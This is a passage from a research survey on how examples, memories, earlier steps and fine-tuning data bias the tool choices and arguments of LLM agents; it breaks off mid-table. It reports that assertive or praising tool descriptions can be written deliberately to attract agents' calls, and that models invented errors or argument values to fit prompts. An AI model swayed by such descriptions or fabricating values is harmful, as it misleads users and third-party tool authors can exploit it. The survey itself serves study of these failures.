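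These models answered with a letter or a plain number, whereas an agent enters a value in a named field. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 and returned the score in a field of structured output. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

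Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A similar note also affected a choice between categories, like the one an agent makes for `visibility`. On an industry dataset with answers labelled by people, a wrong earlier label changed 10.18% of correct judgments to that label.

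But the grading result isn't clear evidence of anchoring on a number. When Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities of different scores for selected models and tasks, adding the note changed them a lot, while changing the prior score from one failing value to another changed them comparatively little. The models may have treated any failing score as a sign that the text was weak. That inference would have been reasonable if the score had been real, and nothing in the prompt indicated that it was random. The values in a sample call, by contrast, aren't presented as information about the event the agent has to book.

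The largest shifts occur when the prompt states the number outright. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages and gave them an exact count that was either two too high or two too low. Between these two prompts, which differed by four errors, the counts reported by two GPT and two Claude models moved by 3.3 to 3.7, while those of two Gemini models moved by about 0.2 or less. In one passage, GPT-4o reached the stated count by inventing five errors. Yang points out that the models may simply have been following an instruction. These figures are best read as an upper limit on the effect of a number in a prompt. An example doesn't specify the correct number, so it should normally have a weaker effect.

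### When the request lacks a value

All these routes matter more if the agent enters a value when it could ask for one. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested how reliably 17 models call tools when requests are imperfect. They invented tool descriptions and matching requests in English, French and Spanish, then altered the requests by leaving out a value the tool needed, adding irrelevant information, or giving a value in a form the model had to convert. A program checked each call for missing, superfluous and wrongly inferred arguments.

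Every kind of alteration lowered accuracy, and leaving out a value lowered it most. The models tended to make the call with an invented value instead of withholding it. They also invented values when they couldn't do a conversion. One request was for Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, using a tool that accepts only coordinates. The sample answer in the paper has the right radius and cuisine, but its coordinates are about two degrees of latitude too far south.

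*Phare* did not vary the examples in the tool descriptions, so it can't show where the invented values came from. It does suggest that agents often reach a point where an example could influence them.

### Irrelevant memories that change tool calls

The closest measured parallel to example bias in arguments involves memories. Many agents store facts about their users and add them to later prompts. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant memories from a user's private life would change the arguments of tool calls at work.

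One set of 105 scenarios covers seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In one scenario, the user's memories mention that they skim novels. The task is to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, using a tool whose `validation_mode` argument has values such as "quick" and "comprehensive". An agent that chooses "quick" because the user reads quickly bases an important setting on an irrelevant detail.

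Dabas and colleagues ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories, and with five or six memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. They repeated every condition five times. For each run, they calculated the share of critical arguments that changed to a worse value than they had without memories. They then subtracted the rate for neutral memories from the rate for biased ones to exclude changes caused merely by extra text in the prompt.

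In all eight models, critical arguments got worse more often with biased memories (38% to 83% of arguments) than with neutral ones (5% to 12%). The difference ranged from 33 to 78 percentage points across models. In a further test, mixing a small share of biased memories into neutral ones produced nearly the full effect.

The researchers also scanned 6,062 real tools on public MCP servers and flagged 10% as having arguments open to this kind of influence. When they tried to induce drift in a sample of the tools, they succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others. One of the arguments was the `visibility` setting for a new project on GitLab, a service for storing code. Memories describing the user as relaxed about risk changed it from private to public, in a scenario where the code was subject to health privacy law. `create_event` offers the same two values.

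Shared words caused part of the drift. In Llama-3.3-70B, the only model whose internals the researchers studied, memories that used the same words as the argument or its worse value drew extra attention when the model chose. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the drift from 33 to 24 percentage points. In another test, the researchers moved each set of memories to a different scenario so that no terms matched. The drift was still 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

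The rest of the effect seems to come from the model treating a preference as an instruction. The researchers told Llama to act on a trait in all its tool calls and recorded how its internal activity changed. Irrelevant memories of the same trait shifted the activity in the same direction. When they shifted the activity in the opposite direction, Llama used the correct value again in 49 of 66 cases.

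These rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because a language model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Dabas and colleagues describe the result as a worst-case test that does not measure how often drift occurs. Unlike a memory, a sample call expresses no preference, so it gives the agent less reason to generalise. But it shares the exact name of the argument and supplies a valid value for it, so it matches the call more closely than any memory of a user's reading habits. The study establishes that irrelevant text in the prompt can change the arguments of otherwise sound tool calls in recent models, but how much a sample call changes them is still unknown.

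### Larger and reasoning models

Ali and colleagues found copying neurons in models that developers would no longer use to build agents. Larger models, or models that reason before they answer, may no longer take values from examples in this way.

Some of the evidence supports this. The smallest models Huang and colleagues tested were anchored on more than half of the questions, and the two reasoning models on a quarter or less. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested much newer models in October and November 2026. Jhang showed them numbers one and a half times too high or too low, said the numbers came from an unrelated random-number generator, and asked for the true quantity. A score of 0 means the number had no effect on the answer, and 1 means the answer moved as far as the number did. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without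 reasoning, scored about 0.95. The much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low.

Other results suggest that newer and more capable models are not always less affected. Among the three Llama models that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, the smallest shifted most, but the one with 8 billion parameters shifted no more than the one with 70 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, both far more capable, shifted more than any of the three. Neither asking a model to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the note reduced the effect. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed Yang's false counts almost as closely as older models from the same companies did. Dabas and colleagues set reasoning to a medium level in the models that allowed it, and still found drift in every model.

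The difference may depend on whether the model can already answer the question correctly. Jhang's questions had factual answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could answer so many of them that he excluded both models' anchoring tests from his main analysis. A model that can already produce the right figure should not shift towards a random one. Earlier work by Owusu and Feldman supports this explanation. They found that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

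An underspecified request offers no such protection, because a call with Dana has no correct length. The newest models' low scores on factual questions are therefore weak evidence about how they fill in an open argument. The format of the answer may also matter. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 0.04 to 0.20, while Qwen3-8B's fell to 0.34.

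Reasoning could even strengthen an example's influence. A careful agent might notice that the user gave no length for Dana's call, look for clues about what is normal in this calendar, and choose 30 minutes because the sample event lasts that long. That choice might be defensible, but it would still depend on a number that the developer may have typed without much thought.

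## Effects on the choice of tool and the order of steps

An agent has to choose a tool before it fills in any arguments, and most tasks need several calls in a sensible order. Examples could influence both decisions, often with larger consequences than a wrong argument value, such as a meeting length of 30 minutes instead of 45. Researchers have tested directly whether models prefer tools whose descriptions contain an example. The evidence on the order of steps is less direct and comes mostly from agents that read instructions, their own earlier steps or records of past tasks.

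### Choosing between identical tools

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how agents choose between two tools that do the same thing but have different descriptions, in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (which also appeared as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*). They took test cases from a benchmark that pairs a user's request with the one tool needed to answer it. To each case they added a second copy of the tool with the same arguments, then edited only one of the two descriptions. In one condition, they added a usage example written by GPT-4o. They ran every case with the tools in both orders, so that a preference for the first tool listed would not be mistaken for a preference for its description.

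The researchers measured each tool's correct usage rate, the share of cases in which the model called the tool with correct arguments at least once and never with incorrect ones. A model could call both tools or neither, so the two rates need not add up to 100%.

Across ten models, tools with an example had a correct usage rate of 53.2%, against 31.5% for the original tools. All ten models used the tools with an example more often, but the size of the difference varied widely. Hammer2.1-7B, a small model trained for tool calling, used the tool with the example in 64.3% of cases and the original in 24.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 49.3% and 41.3%. In a separate test on fewer requests, the difference was slight for GPT-4.1 (47.3% against 41.9%) and larger for Qwen2.5-7B (46.7% against 29.3%).

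Adding an example to one tool's description changed which tool the models used, but did not make their calls more accurate. GPT-4.1 used at least one of the two tools correctly in 80.4% of cases when one had an example, and in 81.0% when both had the original description. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.0% and 76.7%. The two tools did not differ in quality, and preferring the better-documented tool might still be sensible where tools do.

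The researchers compared having an example with having none, so this result is not quite example bias in the strict sense. A swap test would give both calendar services a sample call, one for a "Design review" and the other for a "Dentist appointment", and check whether requests for work meetings went more often to the service with the "Design review" example.

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven models choose among interchangeable tools, using ten groups of five tools from an online marketplace and 100 requests per group. Of the tool features examined, the similarity in meaning between the request and the tool's description best predicted the models' choices. A sample call adds words to a description, so it could make a tool seem a better match for requests that resemble the sample. But neither study varied the content of an example to test this.

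### Whether length explains the preference

Adding an example also makes a description longer, and some models may prefer longer descriptions. To test this, Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the original descriptions and compared these with the ones that had an example. Across the ten models, tools with an example were still used more often, in 49.5% of cases against 33.2%. GPT-4.1 was the only exception, using the tools with lengthened descriptions in 47.9% of cases and those with an example in 41.3%.

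GPT-4o was prompted to lengthen the descriptions with details such as "usage examples or parameter explanations", so some of the lengthened descriptions probably contained examples too. GPT-4.1 may have chosen them more often partly because of those examples, and the other models might have chosen the description with the added example even more often if the lengthened ones had contained no examples.

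Another edit is a better check on length. The researchers appended a translation to each description, adding a good deal of text but no new information about the tool. GPT-4.1 used the translated version and the original almost equally often (44.4% and 43.8%), and Qwen2.5-7B used the translated version slightly less often (37.0% against 39.3%). Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the preference for examples, at least in these two models. A stricter control would add a sentence of the same length that explains the tool without giving a sample value.

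### Assertive wording and list position

Other small changes had much larger effects than an example did. The table gives the correct usage rate of the favoured tool, then of its rival. In the last row, both tools had the same description.

| What set the tool apart | Ten models | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage example | 53.2% / 31.5% | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| Lengthened description | 48.1% / 39.0% | 49.4% / 37.4% | 38.2% / 38.0% |
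| Claim of active maintenance | 61.8% / 30.5% | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Assertive wording | 81.8% / 7.3% | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| First place in the list | not reported | 80.2% / 13.6% | 76.7% / 0.0% |

The assertive wording claimed that the tool was the most effective one for the purpose and "should be called whenever possible". The second part is an instruction, so a model that uses the tool is partly following it. But the claim of effectiveness alone made GPT-4.1 strongly prefer the tool, at 79.5% against 18.0%. When one tool had the assertive wording and the other had an example, the ten models used the first in 70.1% of cases and the second in 15.5%.

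List position also mattered far more than an example. Qwen2.5-7B never made a correct call to the second of two identical tools. Its overall results imply that when the second tool had an example, the model used it in at least about 17% of cases. It still usually chose the first tool.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found similarly large effects in two newer models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang wrote pairs of tool listings and added praise to one listing in each pair, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". The praise contained no numbers or claims about what the tool could do, and neutral filler kept the listings about equal in length. Each model had to call exactly one tool. Four kinds of praise together raised the praised tool's share of the calls from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini.

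These changes of about 43 percentage points are larger than they look beside the table, because a 96% share leaves 4% for the rival, a gap of 92 points between the two tools. The average gap for a usage example was about 22 points. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but praise was clearly the stronger influence.

With two identical listings, both of Wang's models chose the first tool more often, by 72 points. In an exploratory test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. An application that always lists its tools in the same order could therefore favour one tool with one model and a different tool with another.

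With longer lists, position seems to matter most when the model has little other reason to prefer one tool. Blankenstein and colleagues rotated each list of five tools so that every tool came first once, then measured how far the models' choices departed from an even split. On their scale, 0 means each tool or position received a fifth of the calls, and 0.8 means one received them all. The average for position ranged from 0.17 in the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 in DeepSeek-V3.2, and the average for particular tools from 0.25 to 0.37. Position tended to matter more in groups where no tool was a clear favourite.

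All these tests gave the models tools that could do the same job. An example or praise is less likely to change the choice when only one tool can carry out the request. Wang also tested praise on tools that were unsuitable for the task. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, however much its listing praised it. But praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool whose numerical limit was too low. In one task, the agent had to book an event for 40 people using either a calendar tool that allowed 5 attendees or one that allowed 100. Nano chose the tool with the 5-person limit 5% of the time without praise and 35% with it, while mini never chose it. It is unknown whether a usage example would also lead a model to choose an unsuitable tool.

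A tool's author can exploit these effects deliberately, by writing a description to attract calls.

### Following a sample workflow

An example can also show several calls in sequence. Suppose the calendar's documentation includes a sample workflow that calls `find_free_slot`, then `create_event`, then `send_invitation`. The user who typed "Put a call with Dana on Tuesday afternoon" did not ask the agent to contact Dana, but an agent that repeats the whole sequence will email her anyway. The user may have wanted to check the time first, and the agent can't take the email back.

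The copying of argument values suggests one way this could happen. In the sample, `send_invitation` follows `create_event`, so an agent that has written the first call becomes more likely to write the second. The agent may also take the sample workflow as a sign that invitations are normal practice. A swap test could check for this effect by replacing the workflow with an equally valid one that leaves out the invitation, but the available evidence comes from less controlled comparisons.

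*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares what an agent does with and without a skill. In one case, the skill ended with a step to "commit and document", and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, the agent went on to validate its work, which was necessary to pass the tests. The skill's steps left out validation without telling the agent to skip it, but the agent seems to have treated the last step as the end of the job. On easy tasks, a skill could have the opposite effect and keep the agent working after it had the result. These cases rest on one run in each condition, so ordinary variation could explain some of the differences.

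A template can override an explicit requirement. In one case from *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), the task specified where the agent should save some files. Without a skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved them there and passed all 16 checks. With a relevant skill, it used the location in the skill's template instead, and its pass rate fell to 12.5%. The agent probably copied the template's details along with its structure because the template matched the task so closely. This is a single case with a fairly small model.

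*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving agents records of earlier runs. One was a workflow memory, a cleaned-up record of the steps, and the other was a skill distilled from the same runs. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time with neither. Its success rate fell to 44.5% with a workflow memory from five successful runs and rose to 75.5% with the corresponding skill.

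So an accurate record of successful work can make an agent less successful. The researchers attribute this mainly to the irrelevant exploration and failed attempts in such records, which can lead an agent to drift off task or run out of time. Their success rates don't separate the effect of repeating unsuitable steps from the effect of having more text to read. With Google's Gemini agent on the same benchmark, however, the workflow memory raised success from 50.0% to 62.3%.

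Jiang and colleagues examined how the agents had used skills and attributed 65.7% of cases to what they call procedural anchoring, in which a skill steers the agent towards a reliable sequence of steps. They attributed only 4.5% to the skill supplying a missing fact. Unlike the numerical anchoring of argument values, procedural anchoring describes a benefit, but the benefit and the risk probably have the same source. An agent that readily follows a good sequence may also follow one that is too specific or meant for another task, and the study found that skills failed for these reasons.

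*Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) suggests that a single example can make a general procedure concrete but can also commit the agent to a path that doesn't suit the task. In its tests on 30 tasks, however, how a skill was presented affected pass rates less, and less consistently, than whether the agent had a skill at all.

### Repeating its own earlier steps

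An agent can also treat its own earlier steps as examples. After twenty similar steps, its prompt contains twenty unplanned demonstrations. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes this in Manus, a general-purpose agent that makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it "often falls into a rhythm" and repeats similar actions because the prompt is full of them. Ji reports that this leads to drift, overgeneralisation and sometimes hallucination. This is a developer's observation without measurements. If the first five candidates all need an employment history check, for example, the agent may run the same check on the sixth, whose qualifications are the real problem.

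*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that saw their full history with agents that saw only their six most recent rounds, in eight environments that included mazes, online shopping and games. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with the full history and 64.9 with the short one. In the mazes, where going back over the same ground is an obvious risk, it scored 39 with the full history and 74 with the short one.

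The researchers examined the model's attention to earlier text to look for imitation. As the model wrote a new response, it paid particular attention to the same position in its previous responses. For example, when writing the tenth word, it attended to words around the tenth place in earlier responses. As the history got longer, the model's attention to its own responses grew, while its attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

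This pattern is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove that imitation caused the lower scores, because a long history can also distract an agent in other ways. A short history was not always better. GPT-4o-mini's averages were nearly equal, at 64.6 with the full history and 66.0 with the short one, and it did better with the full history in online shopping and household tasks. Those tasks may depend more on remembering what the agent has already found.

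Ji recommends leaving failed actions in the prompt because the visible error makes the model less likely to repeat them. However, *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that in conversations, models stuck to their previous reasoning about equally strongly whether it was good or bad. Both can be true if agents avoid repeating a poor step when it produces an explicit error message but not when it appears to succeed. In the résumé review, an unnecessary check produces no error, so nothing would discourage the agent from repeating it.

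*DeLoop* (2026) reports that agents kept repeating actions even when they had summaries designed to preserve what they had already done.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, tried to separate the effect of an agent's own action from the effect of the information it produced. They assembled 245 cases in which a web search had returned irrelevant results, so that the right next step was to search again. The model saw the same results either as the outcome of its own search or as outside information. Nearly all the models did better, by roughly 15% to 30%, when the results were presented as outside information. When the search was their own, they more often went on to open one of the irrelevant pages.

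Zhang and colleagues conclude that models become less objective about their own choices. Another possible explanation is habit. Search results that follow a search call look like part of a familiar sequence in which the next step is to open a page, but the same results presented as reference material do not. If habit is the cause, a sample workflow of "search, open, summarise" could strengthen it, though the experiment did not include one.

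### Examples from past tasks

Some agents keep records of finished tasks and retrieve similar ones when they get a new request. Each record pairs a request with the agent's actions, so it works as a demonstration. Unlike the examples in a tool description, these demonstrations change as the agent works, and they may contain its mistakes.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the earlier output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks should have similar solutions.

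In a more convincing test with the driving agent, the researchers kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's own earlier paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so the content of the demonstrations must have affected what the agent did. This is close to a swap test, but the two sets of examples differed in quality, not just in incidental details.

Errors could also build up. The table compares a fixed set of initial records with two ways of adding new ones. The figures are success rates for the driving agent and accuracy for the other two agents.

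| Records in memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed initial set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task added | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only tasks that pass a strict check added | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every task made two of the agents perform worse than adding none, even though it gave them many more examples. With a strict check, the same tendency to follow past work helped.

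Removing a bad example may not end its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied agents that also write general rules based on their past tasks. Suppose a calendar agent concludes from a sample workflow that every event needs an invitation, and follows this rule for a week. Even if a developer then deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from its records, which are now full of invitations. The paper reports links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with such a cycle but don't prove it.

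They also compared different kinds of memory using three models and three benchmarks. Averaged over the nine combinations, agents that stored only records of what they had done succeeded 53.5% of the time. Agents that stored both records and rules succeeded 49.3% of the time, and a basic agent with neither succeeded 40.6% of the time. Memory therefore helped overall, but storing rules as well as records reduced the benefit.

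## Demonstrations in fine-tuning data

Unlike a sample call in a tool description or an agent's record of a past task, a demonstration can't be deleted from a model that has been trained on it. Fine-tuning makes the demonstrated calls more likely in response to later prompts, even when the documentation in a prompt contradicts those calls.

### What the training loss rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the model is given a request and predicts the demonstrated response one token at a time. The loss for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the demonstrated token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. Since the loss depends only on q, it doesn't distinguish between a token the task required and one the author could have chosen differently. If a demonstration books 30 minutes for a request that mentions no length, a model that gave most of the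 probability to 45 incurs a loss, although 45 would have suited the user just as well.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 calls to `create_event`, all for requests that leave the length open. The duration is 30 minutes in 900 of them and 45 in the other 100, and nothing in the requests predicts which. If q is the model's probability for 30, the average loss on the duration is:

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

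The derivative, −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), is zero when q = 0.9. The loss at that point is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigns both lengths equal probability and 0.47 for one that assigns 99% probability to 30. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the data.

The agent's calls can be more one-sided than its probabilities. If the application samples directly from those probabilities, 90% of open requests get 30 minutes. Many applications lower the temperature, which favours likely tokens, and at a temperature of 0.5 the share rises to almost 99%. An application that always takes the most probable token gets 30 every time.

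This calculation applies only to open requests. If users in the training data had stated their preferred lengths, the model could have learned to take the duration from the request. If the 45-minute events had all been interviews, it could have learned to book 45 minutes for interviews and 30 for everything else.

Real models only roughly reproduce the proportions in their training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. The model answered general chat prompts from another dataset in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. The habit therefore persisted without examples in the prompt and spread well beyond maths. The shares also depended on something other than the fine-tuning data, perhaps the model's earlier tendencies. This is a close measured parallel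 to the `create_event` case, although it concerns the language of an answer rather than a tool argument.

Developers can also give some tokens more weight in the loss than others. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* that standard fine-tuning overfits to boilerplate, such as fixed formats and stock phrases. To find the boilerplate, they paired each request in 1% of the data with another request's response and trained a model on the mismatched pairs. They classed the tokens that became easier to predict as boilerplate, because those tokens hardly depended on the request. They then trained on the full data, giving more weight to whichever group of tokens had the higher loss, usually the reasoning tokens. Average scores on four tool-use benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 59.3 for one Llama model and from 55.4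 to 60.0 for another.

A value of 30 that appears in most calls would also remain predictable after such shuffling, so this method might well treat it as boilerplate. If the method gave the rarer 45s three times as much weight, the loss would be lowest when the model assigned 30 a probability of 75% instead of 90%. Ye and colleagues measured only whether agents completed tasks correctly, so it is unknown whether their method reduces this kind of bias.

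### Too few values in the training data

It is hard to establish whether real training sets are as lopsided as the invented one, because few researchers have looked at argument values separately. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) notes that researchers working on tool calling treat an accurate call as a single unit and have not studied how models generate argument values as a separate problem.

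Language models write much of the training data for tool calling, and they tend to choose common values. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence of this. In ToolACE, a widely used public dataset, US dollars dominate the currency arguments. The researchers also repeatedly asked a language model for values such as city names and measured the variety in samples of 20. The samples were about as varied as four or five equally common groups would be.

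In their remedy, a model proposes values that differ from the existing ones, a program keeps those that add most to a measure of diversity, and a filter rejects implausible calls. The model then writes a user request to match the finished call. Values from this process reached nearly the maximum diversity score possible for a sample of 20. Swapping values in existing examples worked less well and reduced the variety in APIGen, another public dataset.

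The researchers fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on equal amounts of data from each source. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, accuracy was 85.2% with the varied data, 77.8% with ToolACE and 77.1% with APIGen.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the values, because the new dataset also had more varied requests and harder distractors (related tools that the agent should not call). The advantage over ToolACE was largest, at 25 percentage points, on requests that needed several different tools at once, and was only 3.7 points on simple calls to a single tool. This suggests that the structure of the examples mattered a good deal. The accuracy scores also don't measure whether the model became less likely to choose dollars when a user didn't name a currency.

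Variety can also make demonstrations less realistic. When the researchers varied the arguments of every tool in a multi-call example, implausible combinations became too frequent, so they varied only one tool's arguments per example. A calendar dataset with equal numbers of 5-minute and 5-hour meetings would be varied but would teach an agent poor habits. For open requests, the developer has to decide what distribution of meeting lengths the agent should learn, and the most diverse one is seldom right.

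### Names that outlast the documentation

The evidence on names is stronger. A tool's name is often arbitrary, but a fine-tuned model may continue to rely on the names it saw in training.

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the function and argument names in a benchmark with random strings. The descriptions still contained enough to choose a tool and fill in its arguments, yet the accuracy of xLAM-1B-fc, a small model trained for tool calling, dropped sharply. *Hammer* also describes how a familiar argument name can lead to a wrong value. If `timeout` was a whole number of seconds in training, a model may write 10 for a tool whose description asks for text such as "10s".

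The proposed remedy, function masking, applies the same replacement during training. It changes the names in both the tool descriptions and the correct answers, so the model has to use the descriptions to make the right call. It also replaces the default values of arguments with random ones and adds these new values to the descriptions. When names were masked in the test, a model trained this way lost much less accuracy than xLAM-1B-fc.

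Lin and colleagues also applied their masking method to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Across five sets of tests that scored both tool choice and arguments, the resulting model averaged 74.9, against 67.7 for an xLAM model with a similar base and largely the same training data. Its training data included 7,500 extra examples with no suitable tool, so masking may not account for the whole difference. Masking more of the examples slowed learning on the training task but improved results on a different benchmark.

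Masking therefore made models less dependent on names, in tests that included arguments. But the researchers didn't test the random defaults separately or examine which values the model chose for open requests. Because masking trains a model to rely on descriptions, it may also make the model more sensitive to the examples in them. The later Hammer model that Faghih and colleagues tested favoured tools with a usage example more strongly than the average model did, but its other training could explain that.

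In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in agents trained on whole sequences of actions. They renamed the actions in 16 test environments and updated the instructions to match, but left the tasks and the effects of the actions unchanged. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a fine-tuned agent based on Llama 2 scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. When the researchers renamed `click` to `press`, fine-tuned agents sometimes kept writing `click`, even though the environment listed the valid actions. In another environment, an agent repeated an old command even after several error messages.

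Renaming sometimes hurt other models. GPT-3.5, which had not trained on these sequences, scored slightly better in WebShop with the new names, but GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with the symbols. The effect of training also varied. After Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on another set of demonstrations, renaming lowered its score by only 2 to 6 points in WebShop but by 19 to 27 in a simulated science laboratory. Even in the laboratory, it did better with the new names than it had before fine-tuning, so the demonstrations had taught it something useful besides the old names.

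Gu and colleagues also offered agents the old and new names for the same action side by side. Their Interface Reliance measure is roughly the average ratio of old-name calls to new-name calls, so 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two fine-tuned agents scored 15.5 and 9.9, while two models without this training scored about 1. In WebShop, however, the fine-tuned agents scored about 1, even though their performance had collapsed without the old names. An agent can apparently depend on a familiar name without preferring it when both are available.

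### Training for consistency

Rewarding success instead of imitation does not automatically remove such habits. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) points out that if the tools never change during training, an agent that reads the descriptions and an agent that recognises familiar names earn the same reward. Similarly, a reward that accepts durations of both 30 and 45 minutes does not discourage a model's habit of choosing 30.

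Training on several versions of each tool helps, but the model can still learn a shortcut that works for all of them and fails on a new kind of change. Tajdini and colleagues therefore add a penalty for inconsistency. They replace tool names with neutral labels such as `function_01`, then make a second version of each training example with new labels, a different order and an inferior copy of every tool. Because they built both versions, they know which tools correspond. The penalty grows with the difference between the model's probabilities for corresponding tools, measured by KL divergence (a standard way to compare two probability distributions).

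In function-calling tests, changes absent from training reduced an ordinarily trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%. The new method recovered 10.5% without reducing accuracy on the original tools.

The penalty covers only the choice of tool, and ordinary training still determines the arguments. A developer could in principle extend it to argument values by giving the model two descriptions of `create_event`, one with a 30-minute sample and one with a 45-minute sample, and penalising any difference in the durations it chose for the same request. This would make the swap test a training objective. Tajdini and colleagues did not try it, though they note that the method requires only actions with known probabilities and a change after which each action can still be matched to its equivalent.

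### Learning how much to copy

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to examples in later prompts. Some developers put examples in the training prompts so that the model practises using them. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of those examples affects the result. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on translation but also on turning questions into database queries and parsing requests in several languages.

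When the examples in the training prompts were chosen at random, the model learned the task but gained little from examples, even when a later prompt contained a very close match. When the examples were chosen for their similarity to each request, the model used close matches well but often did worse without one. It also became somewhat more likely to copy an unrelated answer. One such model, asked to translate a sentence about side effects in clinical trials into Lithuanian, gave the translation from one of the examples instead, which said that each tablet contained 121.3 mg of lactose.

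To measure this blind copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the test sentence among the examples, then shuffled the translations so that none matched its source. They measured how closely the model's output resembled any translation other than the one now attached to the paraphrase. Models trained on similar examples scored higher than the others. The measure is imperfect because the correct translation is still among the examples, attached to an unrelated sentence, so a model that translates well without copying also scores some points. The researchers present it as a stress test, not an estimate of how often copying happens in use.

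Their remedy is to vary how relevant the examples are. Half of the training prompts contain random examples, a quarter contain only examples that resemble the request, and the remaining quarter contain one example chosen with a preference for similarity and others chosen at random. The researchers also add some paraphrases of the request with the correct answer. The resulting models generally did well whether or not the prompt contained a close match, and copied less than models trained only on similar examples. On some translation tasks, mixing prompts that had random examples with prompts that had similar ones worked as well if neither method used paraphrases, so combining both kinds of example in a single prompt may not be essential.

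None of these tests involved tool calls, but the same problem could arise with them. If most training prompts resembled Anthropic's weather demonstration, in which the sample and the request name the same city, a model could reduce its loss by copying the sample's city and ignoring the request. A contrasting set would include many cases in which the sample shows San Francisco and the user asks about Nairobi. For open requests, the set would also need to repeat the same request with different samples but keep the same sensible duration as the target, so that copying the sample would not reduce the loss.

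### The habit of always acting

Sometimes the incidental feature belongs to the whole dataset rather than to any one demonstration. Developers usually collect demonstrations of agents completing harmless tasks. Each demonstration can be a good example, but if every request in the dataset leads to an action, a model may learn to act on any request.

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmless demonstrations of web browsing and coding. It measured how often models completed ordinary tasks and how often they completed or refused harmful ones, before and after fine-tuning. The table shows five of these comparisons.

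| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
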